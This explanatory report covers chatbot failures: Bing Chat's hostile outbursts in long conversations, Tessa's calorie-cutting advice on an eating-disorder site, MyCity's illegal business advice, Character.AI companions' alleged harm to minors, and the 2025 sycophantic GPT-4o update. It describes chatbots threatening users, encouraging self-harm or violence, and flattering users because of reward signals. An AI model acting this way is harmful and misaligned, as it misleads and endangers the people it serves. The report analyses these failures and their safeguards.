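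It is also unclear which model Gupta was using. Microsoft described the Indian trials as based on earlier models. But Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* reports that a New Yorker investigation in April 2026 found Microsoft had tested GPT-4 through Bing in India in 2022 without clearance from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. A Microsoft document on its safety policies lists GPT-4 among the models the board had reviewed, which is compatible with the New Yorker's finding if the review came after the test.

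### How a long conversation weakens instructions

Microsoft's explanation that long conversations "confuse" the model is vague, but the way a language model writes makes the effect understandable.

1. The system prompt and the conversation so far reach the model as one text, so it does not consult its instructions separately before each reply.

2. The instructions stay the same length while everything else grows. Suppose a system prompt has 600 words and each turn, meaning one question and its reply, adds 200. After 15 turns, the prompt makes up a sixth of the text, and after 50 turns about 6%. Pages retrieved from the web reduce its share further. Influence does not simply follow word count, since training can teach a model to give a system prompt extra weight, but the instructions have more and more text to compete with.

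3. The model's own replies become examples for it to follow. One sulky answer makes a second more probable, because text usually continues in the manner in which it began. After ten such answers, a polite search assistant would be an odd continuation.

4. The user's messages push in the same direction. Somebody who argues with the chatbot supplies half of a quarrel, and the model tends to supply the other half. An affectionate or anxious user can draw it into a different style in the same way.

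5. In some systems, a conversation can outgrow the amount of text that the model can take in at once. The software then has to drop or summarise something. If it drops old instructions or corrections, the model can no longer follow them.

Longer conversations would be more likely to contain a hostile reply even if length did not weaken the chatbot's instructions. If every reply has a 1% risk of being hostile, the chance of at least one hostile reply is about 5% in five turns, 14% in 15 and 39% in 50. To tell whether length weakens the instructions, a company has to compare the failure rate of the fifth reply with that of the fiftieth. Microsoft's posts do not give those rates.

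### Five turns per session

On February 17, Microsoft limited Bing Chat conversations to five turns each and users to 50 turns a day. In its post *Updates to Chat*, Microsoft explained that after five turns the user would have to start a new topic, and the software would clear the earlier text. Clearing the text removes any quarrel the model has been continuing but keeps its instructions. Microsoft could make these changes immediately, without retraining the model or knowing exactly what had caused the problem.

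Microsoft had reported problems in conversations of 15 or more questions, so the five-turn limit also ended many conversations that, by its own account, were unlikely to go wrong. The company said that the vast majority of testers found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Those figures don't measure how much people valued very long conversations. Microsoft's first-week post had welcomed people who used the chat for entertainment and for exploring the world more generally. Under the limit, someone planning a holiday, for example, had to repeat the budget, the dates and the children's ages after every fifth answer.

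Bing also became abrupt. When users asked about its feelings or about Sydney, it replied that it preferred not to continue the conversation. Zo had ended conversations about religion in much the same way.

Users complained, and within days Microsoft raised the limit to six turns per session and 60 per day (Windows Central, *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*). It soon allowed 100 turns a day and stopped counting ordinary searches towards the total. Microsoft raised the session limit to eight turns, then to ten with 120 a day (Neowin, *Bing Chat increases individual chat turns sessions from 8 to 10*), and then to 15 with 150 a day (Windows Central, *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day*). It also tested a choice between precise, balanced and creative replies, which let people have a chattier Bing without making it the default. In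 May it ended the waiting list.

Microsoft sensibly relaxed the limit on conversation length in small steps, so it could watch for trouble at each length before allowing the next. By the time it permitted 15 turns, it had returned to the length at which it first located the problem, so it must have been relying on other changes to the system. Business Today (2023) reported that it took months of work before people could have long conversations without strange outbursts, and that Bing still often gave wrong answers.

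### Comparing Bing with ChatGPT

ChatGPT and Bing Chat both used OpenAI models, talked to people in private windows and attracted users who wanted to test their limits. Hostile users are therefore a poor explanation for why Microsoft had to restrict Bing so quickly, though nobody measured whether the two audiences were equally hostile. Using an OpenAI model was also not enough to cause the failure.

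ChatGPT and Bing Chat differed in too many other ways to draw further conclusions from comparing them. Bing had a newer model, a different system prompt, the Sydney persona, Microsoft's own adjustments and access to the web. An opinion article in Neowin suggested that ChatGPT fared better partly because it did not read the live internet. Web access made some failures possible, since Bing could not otherwise have found a user's tweets and threatened the user over them. It may also have exposed the model to news stories about its own misbehaviour.

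When Gupta complained in November 2022, the press had not yet written about Sydney's outbursts, so such stories cannot have been the original cause of the hostile replies. ChatGPT had not been released either, so the replies began before Microsoft was competing with its success. Haste may still explain why Microsoft launched Bing Chat before fixing them. OpenAI had warned Microsoft about releasing a chatbot based on an unfinished version of GPT-4 too early, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Siasat Daily's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*.

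To separate the effects of the model and the persona, researchers would have needed to run Bing's model with ChatGPT's instructions. They would also have needed to send both versions the same messages with search switched off to test the effect of web access. Even a clear result would have applied only to those versions. ChatGPT later had serious failures in long conversations too, so its good fortune in early 2023 did not prove that its design could withstand them.

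### The same error in a search engine

Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that a single false statement had become a major issue for Google and Microsoft because people expect facts from a search engine. They had been more forgiving of a playful chatbot. In the *Avatar* exchange, for example, Bing had current search results but still got the year wrong on the kind of question that people ask a search engine. ChatGPT's training data ended in 2021, so a user might have excused it for not knowing about a film released in December 2022.

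A maker's claims about a chatbot can affect how much damage its errors do, as well as how angry people get. People who have been told to expect mistakes may be more likely to check a medical answer before acting on it than people who trust a search engine. But a warning is a weak safeguard when the product's design encourages people to ignore it. Galactica displayed four disclaimers, but it was a tool for writing scientific papers, and someone who later read a paper written with it would not have seen them.

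## Tessa and MyCity: chatbots for narrow public services

People have even more reason to expect correct answers from a health charity or a city government than from a search engine. In May 2023, Tessa, a chatbot on the website of the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), gave out weight-loss advice. New York City's MyCity chatbot told business owners that they could take workers' tips and refuse cash, both of which are illegal there. Both chatbots gave these answers to ordinary, polite questions. NEDA withdrew Tessa within a day of seeing the evidence, while the city kept MyCity online for almost two years after journalists exposed its errors.

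### Tessa's script

Tessa began as a prevention programme for women aged 18 to 30 at risk of an eating disorder. The university researchers who designed it already had an online course that worked better with a human moderator, but moderators cost too much to provide for large numbers of people. They turned the course into eight scripted conversations, and the company X2AI, later called Cass, supplied the software.

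Tessa asked a question, sorted the user's answer into a category such as positive, negative or unsure, and sent the prewritten reply for that category. It could pick the wrong reply but could not write a new one, so an expert could read everything it might send before anyone used it.

*Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021) reports a randomised trial of this version. The researchers assigned 700 women at high risk either to Tessa or to a waiting list and followed them for six months. Concerns about weight and shape fell slightly more in the Tessa group, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Overall symptoms of eating disorders also improved more at three months, but not at six. Tessa made no difference to depression, anxiety or acceptance of thinness as an ideal.

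The odds of staying free of a clinical eating disorder for six months were 2.13 times as high in the Tessa group as in the waiting-list group. For example, if 90 out of 100 women on the waiting list stayed free of one, about 95 out of 100 would with Tessa. The trial could not show whether a web page with the same content would have worked as well, because the women on the waiting list got nothing.

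*The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) examined what people wrote to the scripted Tessa. The chatbot received 52,129 comments from 2,409 users, and seven reviewers read the transcripts every month for half a year. Some of the prewritten praise did not suit what users had written. When Tessa asked for a small healthy-eating goal, one user wrote "Don't eat", and Tessa suggested a pat on the back for the hard work. The team changed the reply to thank users for thinking about the question. The new reply no longer praised the goal, but it still did not address it.

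Another user wrote that negative talk about their body was only "hurting myself". The phrase set off Tessa's suicide check, the conversation became repetitive, and the user left. But the reviews helped. About half of the comments, 26,305, arrived after the team had made many corrections, and the team found only minor errors in those conversations.

*Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* objects that even this Tessa was not truly scripted, because it used an AI program to judge the tone of users' answers. The objection to the label is fair, but the program only chose among replies that people had written, so although Tessa could praise a user for not eating, it could not invent a calorie target.

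### Weight-loss advice on an eating-disorder website

NEDA put Tessa on its website in February 2022, and later that year Cass added a feature that generated new answers to users' questions. On March 31, 2023, NEDA told staff that it would close its telephone helpline and move to Tessa, according to the timeline in *Preventing Another Tessa* (2025). NEDA later denied that Tessa was a replacement. In late May, news reports about the helpline led many people to try the chatbot on NEDA's website.

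One of them was Sharon Maxwell, a consultant on eating disorders who had struggled with one for years. Maxwell asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. Tessa mentioned "healthy eating habits", and when Maxwell asked for details, it recommended losing one to two pounds a week by eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than the body uses, according to WYSU's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023). Tessa gave the same weekly weight-loss target to Alexis Conason, a psychologist who treats eating disorders.

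Doctors consider this advice generally safe for people who need to lose weight for their health, but not for somebody with anorexia, according to The Wall Street Journal's *A Chatbot Was Designed to Help Prevent Eating Disorders* (2023). Counting calories can be a symptom of the disorder.

NEDA at first dismissed Maxwell's complaint, then deleted its statement, according to *NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice*. NEDA took Tessa down on May 30, less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent screenshots.

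Cass counted about 25 messages with unhealthy advice among the 25,000 that users and Tessa exchanged over the holiday weekend, or 0.1%. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, told The Wall Street Journal that 5,200 people had used Tessa before then without complaining to the organisation. (The Washington Times (2023) quotes an earlier statement from Thompson that gives the number as more than 2,500.)

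The lack of complaints is weak evidence that earlier users had received only safe advice. Thompson described the weekend's traffic as a 600% increase, so an ordinary weekend would have had about 3,600 messages. At the same rate, three or four of them would have contained harmful advice. The true number may have been lower, because the new visitors asked many questions about weight loss. Even so, harmful advice might have gone unreported, because a person with an eating disorder might welcome a diet plan.

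Tessa's best-documented advice went to people who were checking up on the chatbot and recognised the problem. It is unknown whether anyone followed the advice and came to harm.

### Who knew that Tessa could write its own replies?

Thompson first blamed "bad actors" and said the arrangement with Cass did not allow generated replies, according to TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice*. Thompson also quoted Michiel Rauws, the head of Cass, as saying he was still trying to work out how a "closed system" had produced such content.

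About a week later, Rauws gave a different account in The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023), saying that Cass had added generative AI to its chatbots, including Tessa, in 2022 and that this complied with its contract with NEDA. Thompson replied that nobody had consulted NEDA, which believed the original program was still running. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, one of Tessa's designers, said the chatbot had been built so that it could not go off its script.

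The two sides also disagree about earlier warnings. In October 2022, NEDA passed on screenshots in which Tessa told the head of another eating-disorder charity to choose fruit over an "unhealthy snack" such as chips. Rauws said this answer came from the script, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that the researchers had written it. Rauws told WYSU that NEDA had reported another bad answer in early 2023, from the generative feature. Thompson did not know which incident Rauws meant.

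NEDA's claim that it didn't know about the upgrade is plausible, since Rauws himself had apparently called Tessa a closed system days before explaining the upgrade. Even if a contract permits an upgrade, the customer may not be told when it happens. But NEDA had at least one warning that Tessa was giving advice its designers did not recognise, and it seems to have treated the problem as a single sentence to delete. Chan and colleagues had recommended reading transcripts even after a chatbot was finished, because later changes could introduce new problems. They published that advice a month before Tessa appeared on NEDA's website.

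Thompson said Tessa would stay offline until NEDA and the researchers had rechecked all its content. Fitzsimmons-Craft has since returned to scripted chatbots. A trial record in Syfrah (2025) describes a study, begun in June 2024, of a rules-based chatbot for 400 adolescents at risk of an eating disorder.

### MyCity's promise of accurate answers

New York launched the MyCity chatbot on October 16, 2023, to answer questions about starting and running a business. It used Microsoft's AI service and drew on more than 2,000 city web pages. At the launch, Mayor Eric Adams promised that the chatbot would give "accurate and correct information" because it would not search the whole internet, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Transcript* (2023). Kevin Kim, the small business commissioner, said owners would never again have to go from page to page.

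Limiting the sources helps less than Adams suggested. Such chatbots usually search a collection of documents for relevant passages, then use a language model to write an answer from them. Stanley and Lettie explain that the search becomes less likely to find every relevant document as the collection grows, and the model can still misstate what it finds or make something up. If the search misses the page about cash payments, the model may write that no such rule exists.

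On March 29, 2024, five months after the launch, The Markup's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law* reported the results of testing the chatbot. It wrongly said that restaurants could refuse cash, that employers could take workers' tips, and that funeral homes could conceal their prices. It made similar errors in other languages. When a housing lawyer tried it, it said that landlords could lock tenants out and charge any rent.

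The MyCity chatbot gave inconsistent answers about whether landlords had to accept housing vouchers. It once correctly told a reporter that they did, but it told ten of the reporter's colleagues that they did not. Agreement among its answers was therefore not evidence that they were correct. Stanley and Lettie suggest asking several different language models and using the majority answer. This may help if the models make different mistakes, but asking this chatbot the same question ten times would only have made the city more confident in a false answer.

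The reporters chose questions where a mistake would matter, so their tests do not give an overall error rate. The city said the chatbot had given thousands of people accurate answers, but it did not say how it knew. At least one business owner had also found inaccuracies and already reported them to the head of a restaurant association.

### A stronger disclaimer

The city kept the chatbot online and changed the text on its page. The old text said the bot was trained to provide official business information and might occasionally produce "incorrect, harmful or biased content". The new text called it a beta product and told visitors not to use its answers as legal or professional advice. When a reporter then asked whether it could be used for professional business advice, the chatbot said yes, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence*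 (2024).

Adams admitted that some answers were wrong but argued that letting users find problems is how new technology improves. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, called this "reckless and irresponsible" (Offenhartz, 2024, *New York City's AI chatbot*). That same week, the chatbot told Offenhartz's news agency that an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment and that a restaurant could serve cheese a rat had bitten.

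Stanley and Lettie write that the city recast the launch as a period of testing. This is slightly unfair, because the NYC Mayor's Office used the words "pilot" and "beta" from the start, in *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use* (2023). But the same press release promised "trusted information" on how to avoid violations and fines, so a shopkeeper could hardly be expected to treat the chatbot as an experiment.

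Disclaimers were a poor safeguard for both chatbots. MyCity's page told users to check answers through the links provided, but many answers had no links, and the chatbot was supposed to save users from searching the city's pages themselves. The disclaimer also could not protect a tenant or waiter who was harmed because somebody else believed the chatbot. According to Rauws, Tessa's weight-loss advice came with a suggestion to consult a healthcare provider, but reading the calorie target may harm a person with an eating disorder before they consult anyone.

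### How MyCity ended

During MyCity's beta test, which lasted more than two years, the city improved some of the chatbot's answers, and the chatbot began to accept fewer kinds of questions. It stayed online until the next mayor, Zohran Mamdani, looked for savings to reduce a $12 billion budget gap. In January 2026, Mamdani called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by February 4 and wrote on its page that the "beta test has ended", according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

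Money was the stated reason, but the errors probably contributed, since a member of Mamdani's transition team had read about them and suggested that cutting the chatbot could save money. In October 2026, Mamdani's administration proposed rules for companies' customer-service chatbots. Businesses would have to disclose that they use one, let customers talk to a person and avoid repeatedly giving incorrect information (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*). MyCity would have struggled to meet the last requirement.

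### Why one operator withdrew its chatbot and the other did not

Tessa's advice contradicted NEDA's purpose, and the complaints came from the people NEDA existed to serve. NEDA had helped to fund the original Tessa but paid Cass nothing to run it. Adams had presented MyCity as an example of what his government could do with AI, and the city had reportedly spent nearly $600,000 on its foundations. MyCity's mistakes about tips and vouchers were also easier to describe as faults that engineers would fix one by one. These are plausible motives, though neither operator explained its decision in these terms.

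Users lost more when NEDA closed Tessa than when New York closed MyCity. Callers to NEDA's helpline had been waiting up to a week for a response, and the helpline was about to close. MyCity's users still had the city's web pages and could book free appointments with its business advisers. The city could therefore have suspended its chatbot in 2024 with little loss to the public. NEDA was still right to act at once, because Tessa could harm the people it was meant to protect and nobody yet knew how often it did.

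### Catching polite, plausible and harmful advice

Abuse filters like the ones on the Alexa Prize bots would have let through both "Aim to lose one to two pounds a week" and "You can make your restaurant cash-free", since neither is rude. The questions were innocent too, so they contained nothing for an input filter to block. A filter could detect the harm only if it had information about who is asking or what the law requires.

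Harmful replies are easier to block in a narrow service. The operator of NEDA's chatbot, Tessa, could have blocked every reply containing a calorie target, because nobody needs one from an eating-disorder charity. A general assistant such as ChatGPT cannot use this rule because it also serves people with good medical reasons to lose weight.

Fixed answers are the most reliable protection for predictable questions. New York could have had its lawyers write replies about the minimum wage, tips, cash and housing vouchers, and used the language model for less risky subjects. Los Angeles's chief information officer told Offenhartz that the city avoided language models in its chatbots and closely controlled their content. Fixed answers must still be written well, as Tessa's misplaced praise showed, and updated when the law changes.

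Checking a chatbot's sources is necessary but not enough. Rauws said Tessa's generated answers drew only on authoritative material, and Adams said much the same about MyCity. Sound medical guidance on losing weight was still wrong for Tessa's users, so experts have to ask whom each source is meant for. For MyCity, reviewers also had to check that the answer followed from the city page it was based on.

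Experts can catch some of the remaining errors by reading conversations. Chan and colleagues' reviewers read 4,000 to 5,000 lines in two hours or less, so the 25,000 messages from Tessa's last weekend would have taken them about 10 to 12 hours. A small random sample is more likely to miss rare failures. If one message in 1,000 is harmful, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none. Reviewers could catch more harmful messages by also reading every conversation that mentions weight or calories.

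MyCity needed an even simpler check. City staff could have written 100 common legal questions with known answers and tested the chatbot on them before launch and after every update.

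## Character.AI: companion characters and users under 18

Families who sued Character.AI, an app for chatting with fictional characters, described harm that grew over a long series of intimate conversations, whereas a single answer from Tessa or MyCity could do damage. The company added several safeguards starting in October 2024, and in November 2025 it barred users under 18 from open-ended chats.

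### Characters that users write

Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, two former Google employees, founded Character.AI in November 2021, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Users create most of the characters by giving them personalities and publishing them, and the company's language model writes each character's replies to everyone who chats with it. One popular character "only loves soccer... and you", according to Sherwood News.

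*Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on Character.AI, puts the number of characters at more than 10 million. XiaoIce's makers could design and test its one personality, but reviewing each Character.AI character for just one minute would take staff about 80 working years.

The app gives users many reasons to return. They can keep up conversations with any number of characters, and they get emails from new characters inviting them to start more. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) describes role-play that goes on for weeks or months, with every exchange stored on the company's servers. Users can therefore resume a romance where they left off the night before.

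Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, suggest why such conversations can feel like a relationship. A companion chatbot responds to what the user has just written, carries a history from one day to the next, and seems to have a personality. The researchers analysed 3,930 Reddit posts, apparently by teenagers, about chatbots. The users described comfort and a chance to practise relationships, but also dependence, lost friendships and trouble at school. They could feel guilt or grief even when they knew the companion was software.

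Those posts cannot show how common such problems are, because the researchers found them by searching for words associated with attachment and distress. They also used a language model to guess which writers were teenagers and could not check anyone's age.

### What a message filter misses

In a hypothetical case, a 14-year-old talks to a romantic character every evening. In the first week, the character writes, "I missed you today." A month later, it writes, "Nobody at school understands you like I do." When the user mentions a party, it replies, "Stay with me tonight instead." A filter that checks each message separately would probably pass all three, since they contain no threats or sexual language and would suit an ordinary love story. The user is harmed if they skip the party, then stop seeing friends and eventually stop sleeping.

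Software or a reviewer can notice this only by following the user over time. Useful signs include rising hours of use, late-night chats and growing talk of self-harm. These signs can mislead, because a teenager happily writing a long tragedy with a character would show many of them too. In role-play, a sentence about wanting to die may be a line of dialogue or a plea for help.

Character.AI had the records for this kind of monitoring and gave risk scores to users it had flagged, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). A score protects a user only if it leads to action, such as ending the role-play or connecting the user with a person.

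Microsoft had contained Bing's outbursts by clearing the conversation after five turns. Character.AI could hardly do the same without ruining its product, because its users wanted ongoing stories.

### How many users were children?

Before the ban, Character.AI let Americans sign up from the age of 13. It relied heavily on the age people gave at sign-up, and *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* notes that they could easily give a false age.

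In October 2025, chief executive Karandeep Anand said the app had about 20 million monthly users, of whom fewer than 10% reported being under 18, according to *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*. The Illinois Attorney General counted more than 21 million American accounts in November 2026, with over 2.1 million registered to minors. The number of accounts can exceed the number of users, since one person can open several and abandon them, but the declared share of minors is around a tenth in both counts.

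The true share of accounts held by minors was probably higher, because children who want fewer restrictions have a reason to claim to be adults. If one in ten of the other 18.9 million accounts belonged to such a child, minors would hold about 4 million accounts instead of 2.1 million.

Other evidence suggests a young audience but does not show how large it is. Sherwood News cites traffic data in which 52% of the website's American visitors were aged 18 to 24, twice ChatGPT's share, but the data did not count minors separately. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) examined character descriptions. Of the descriptions that apparently gave an age, 21% in a popular group and 28% in a general one included someone aged 13 to 17. This is weak evidence about users' ages, because adults also write stories set in schools.

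### What the families alleged

In October 2024, Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google, which had recently rehired the founders in a deal worth $2.7 billion. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that year at age 14, and she alleged that his death resulted from long, deeply intimate conversations with the app's characters. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes Setzer's relationship with one of the characters as sexual and romantic.

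Two Texas families sued that December, alleging that characters had sexually and emotionally abused their children and encouraged self-harm and violence, according to Futurism. After one teenager's parents limited screen time, a chatbot allegedly told the teenager that killing them would be acceptable (Engadget's *US Attorneys General tell AI companies they 'will be held accountable'*). This reply differs from the slow harm that Garcia described because a competent output filter could have caught it without access to earlier weeks' messages.

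According to PPC Land, investigators in the Texas case opened test accounts as 13-year-olds and easily reached inappropriate content, including explicit conversations with a character called "CEO." Better age checks would not have helped in that test, because the app already had a child's age and failed to act on it.

Kentucky sued Character.AI on January 8, 2026, in the first state lawsuit over chatbot harm (Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026)). The Kentucky Attorney General (2026) alleged that the company encouraged suicide and isolation and exposed minors to sexual content. The state also alleges that the company lacked age gates and parental consent, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit.

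In January 2026, Character.AI settled several lawsuits brought by families. The settlements did not decide whether the company was at fault, so no jury examined whether the app caused Setzer's death. Causation is hard to establish even with a full chat history, because the conversations can show what the character wrote but not what would have happened without it. An unhappy teenager may spend more time with a chatbot because of the unhappiness, and the chatbot may then make it worse.

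### Free speech and user-written characters

Character.AI asked the federal court in Florida to dismiss Garcia's suit, arguing that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covered its users' right to receive what the characters wrote. If courts fully accepted this argument, a chatbot's conversations would be as protected from parents' lawsuits as a novel is.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. She accepted that the company could raise its users' free-speech rights, but was not prepared to hold at that stage that a chatbot's output is speech. She also allowed claims that treated the app as a defective product, as long as they concerned its design and not the ideas in the conversations. She was ruling on whether the case could proceed, and for that purpose a court assumes that the allegations are true. The parties settled before the court reached a final decision.

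The lack of safeguards such as an age check or a way to report a dangerous conversation is a fault in the app's design, whatever the characters talk about. The distinction between design and ideas is harder to apply to a character's affection, which is both a design choice and the content of the chat.

Another possible defence is that users write the characters, since American law generally shields websites from liability for what their users post. This defence fits a character's published description well but its replies poorly, because a user who writes a "jealous boyfriend" character does not write the messages that the company's model then sends to other people.

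### From pop-ups to exclusion

In October 2024, Character.AI announced its first safeguard after Setzer's death, a pop-up that would direct users to a suicide-prevention line when they used certain phrases about self-harm. It could help in an emergency if the user mentioned self-harm openly, but it would not detect a user's slow withdrawal from friends.

In December 2024, Character.AI introduced a separate model for users under 18, with tighter limits on romantic content. This addressed the Texas investigators' findings, at least for teenagers who had given their real age. A 15-year-old registered as 20 still got the adult model. The app later also gave older teenagers fewer chat styles.

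In March 2025, the company added weekly reports that showed parents how much time a teenager spent on the app and which characters they talked to most. Of the early measures, this came closest to monitoring a teenager's relationship with a character, since a parent could see that their child was spending three hours a night with one of them. But the reports left out the conversations, and a teenager had to invite a parent to receive them. Parents whose child was hiding the app were therefore the least likely to get a report.

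On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for minors by November 25. Until then, it limited minors to two hours of chat a day and planned to lower that limit gradually, according to Fortune (2025). It also introduced a system to estimate or verify users' ages. Teenagers could still make videos and stories with characters. The company called these steps "more conservative than our peers".

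Barring users under 18 from chatting freely removes the need to detect harmful relationships among them, because they cannot form one on the app. This protection depends on the age check. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported doubts about that check the day after the announcement. The ban also did nothing for lonely young adults. In 2026, the company outlined more support for users who mention self-harm and stronger monitoring of conversations, according to *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026). Those measures could also help adults.

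There is little evidence of what teenagers did after the ban. Sherwood News reported that many complained about losing their characters. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* reports anecdotally that young people still get access, citing the characters and funny chats they share on TikTok. Some of those posts may come from 18- and 19-year-olds, or show chats from before the ban. Character.AI could learn more by counting the adult accounts opened on phones where it had just blocked a minor's account, though this would miss teenagers who moved to another app.

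### The case against exclusion

A companion can be useful to a teenager who has nobody to talk to late at night. Some of the young people whose posts Namvarpour and colleagues studied used companions to explore their identity or rehearse a difficult conversation. A ban takes this away from everyone, including those who were not harmed. The study's sample could not show how many were harmed and how many were not.

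Losing a companion can also hurt. Users in the study treated outages and model changes as disruptions to a relationship, and the researchers recommend giving people control over their chat histories and emotional support when they leave. Character.AI gave teenagers 27 days with a falling time limit, which was kinder than an overnight shutdown but still a short time for a teenager who depended on a character every night to find a substitute.

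Teenagers banned by one company may turn to a worse substitute. Competitors remain open to them, and a teenager who has just lost a favourite character may choose the app with the fewest checks. General assistants can also play a romantic character, though some have their own protections for teenagers. This risk is a good argument for rules that cover the whole market, but a weaker one for letting one company continue with a product it cannot make safe for children.

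Age checks also reduce privacy. To exclude users under 18, a company may have to examine adults' faces or identity documents. Users have often told companion chatbots things they would tell nobody else, and linking those conversations to a verified identity makes a leak or sale of the data more serious.

### Selling the conversations

The danger of a sale became real within a year, when Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". But according to Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, the company's court documents describe a business that was unsustainable even without its legal costs. The bankruptcy is therefore poor evidence that either unsafe chats or the loss of teenage users caused the company to fail.

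The platform went up for auction with its users' chat histories. In November, 42 attorneys general asked the court to reject the terms, which would have let a buyer ignore requests to delete data and the company's privacy promises. The Illinois Attorney General noted that the records included confessions to "therapist" characters about self-harm and eating disorders.

On December 2, Character.AI announced that Smirks and Pangs, an entity backed by the investment firm Octave Advisors, had won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the buyer will keep the app running and will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. A court hearing on the sale is scheduled for December 7 and 8.

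Excluding minors' data has the same weakness as the earlier safeguards, because it can cover only the minors the company has identified. The company will pass the buyer the conversations of teenagers who registered as adults, unless its newer age checks caught them.

### What California's SB 243 requires

California's governor approved *Senate Bill No. 243* on October 13, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. These include companion apps and probably some general assistants, but the law exempts customer-service bots and certain others.

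Operators must disclose that the chatbot is an AI, have a protocol for suicide and self-harm, and warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. From July 2027, they must also send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention yearly reports that do not identify users. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, people injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

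Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) notes that the extra protections for minors apply only when the operator knows that a user is a minor. The operator must then remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content. A teenager who claims to be an adult could miss both protections. One who gives their real age could still chat for two hours and 50 minutes every evening, or 85 hours a month, without getting a reminder.

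SB 243 has had little visible effect in court so far. The families' first suits came before it, and Kentucky sued under its own laws. Character.AI announced its ban 16 days after the governor signed the law, but the company was also facing lawsuits and pressure from other states, so the law was at most part of the reason.

California has already replaced the sections on minors. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the governor signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on September 10, 2026, as part of a group of child-safety bills that also limit chatbot sessions. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that operators will have to determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. Operators can rely on an age signal from the user's phone or app store. For browser users, proposed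 rules would allow facial analysis or identity documents but not a self-declared age.

Most of the new duties begin on July 1, 2027. Operators that admit children must assess risks before releasing a chatbot, undergo independent audits, and turn off lasting memory and push notifications by default. If a child seems in imminent danger of suicide, operators must alert a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. Turning off memory is meant to limit the child's relationship with the character, which can't draw on earlier conversations without it.

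An operator that bans minors avoids nearly all of this and only has to check ages and publish how it does so. A small company could easily decide that a ban is cheaper than building a companion suitable for a 15-year-old.

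## ChatGPT in 2025 and 2026: a model update, distressed users and human review

Unlike Character.AI, OpenAI still lets teenagers chat freely with ChatGPT. By 2025, many people were asking this general assistant for deeply personal advice, but OpenAI had not built its launch tests or monitoring around that use. In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT so flattering that OpenAI withdrew the update within days of releasing it. Over the next year and a half, families, researchers and state governments pressed OpenAI on what it does when a user seems suicidal, deluded or dangerous.

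### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it told users what pleased them even when they needed to hear something else. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

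By Sunday, staff could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm without retraining. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The fault came from training. OpenAI still trained ChatGPT to give replies that scored highly, but by 2025 the score combined several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the reply. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

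Suppose, for example, that a user plans to quit a job to build a perpetual-motion machine. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal makes up 80% of the total score and user approval the rest, the honest reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.66. If the main signal makes up only 60%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.64, and training pushes the model toward flattery even though nobody told it to flatter users.

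### Good scores and a bad feeling

Before launch, OpenAI's automated tests of the update's abilities and behaviour generally gave good results. In an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, those users seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, along with answers to high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide.

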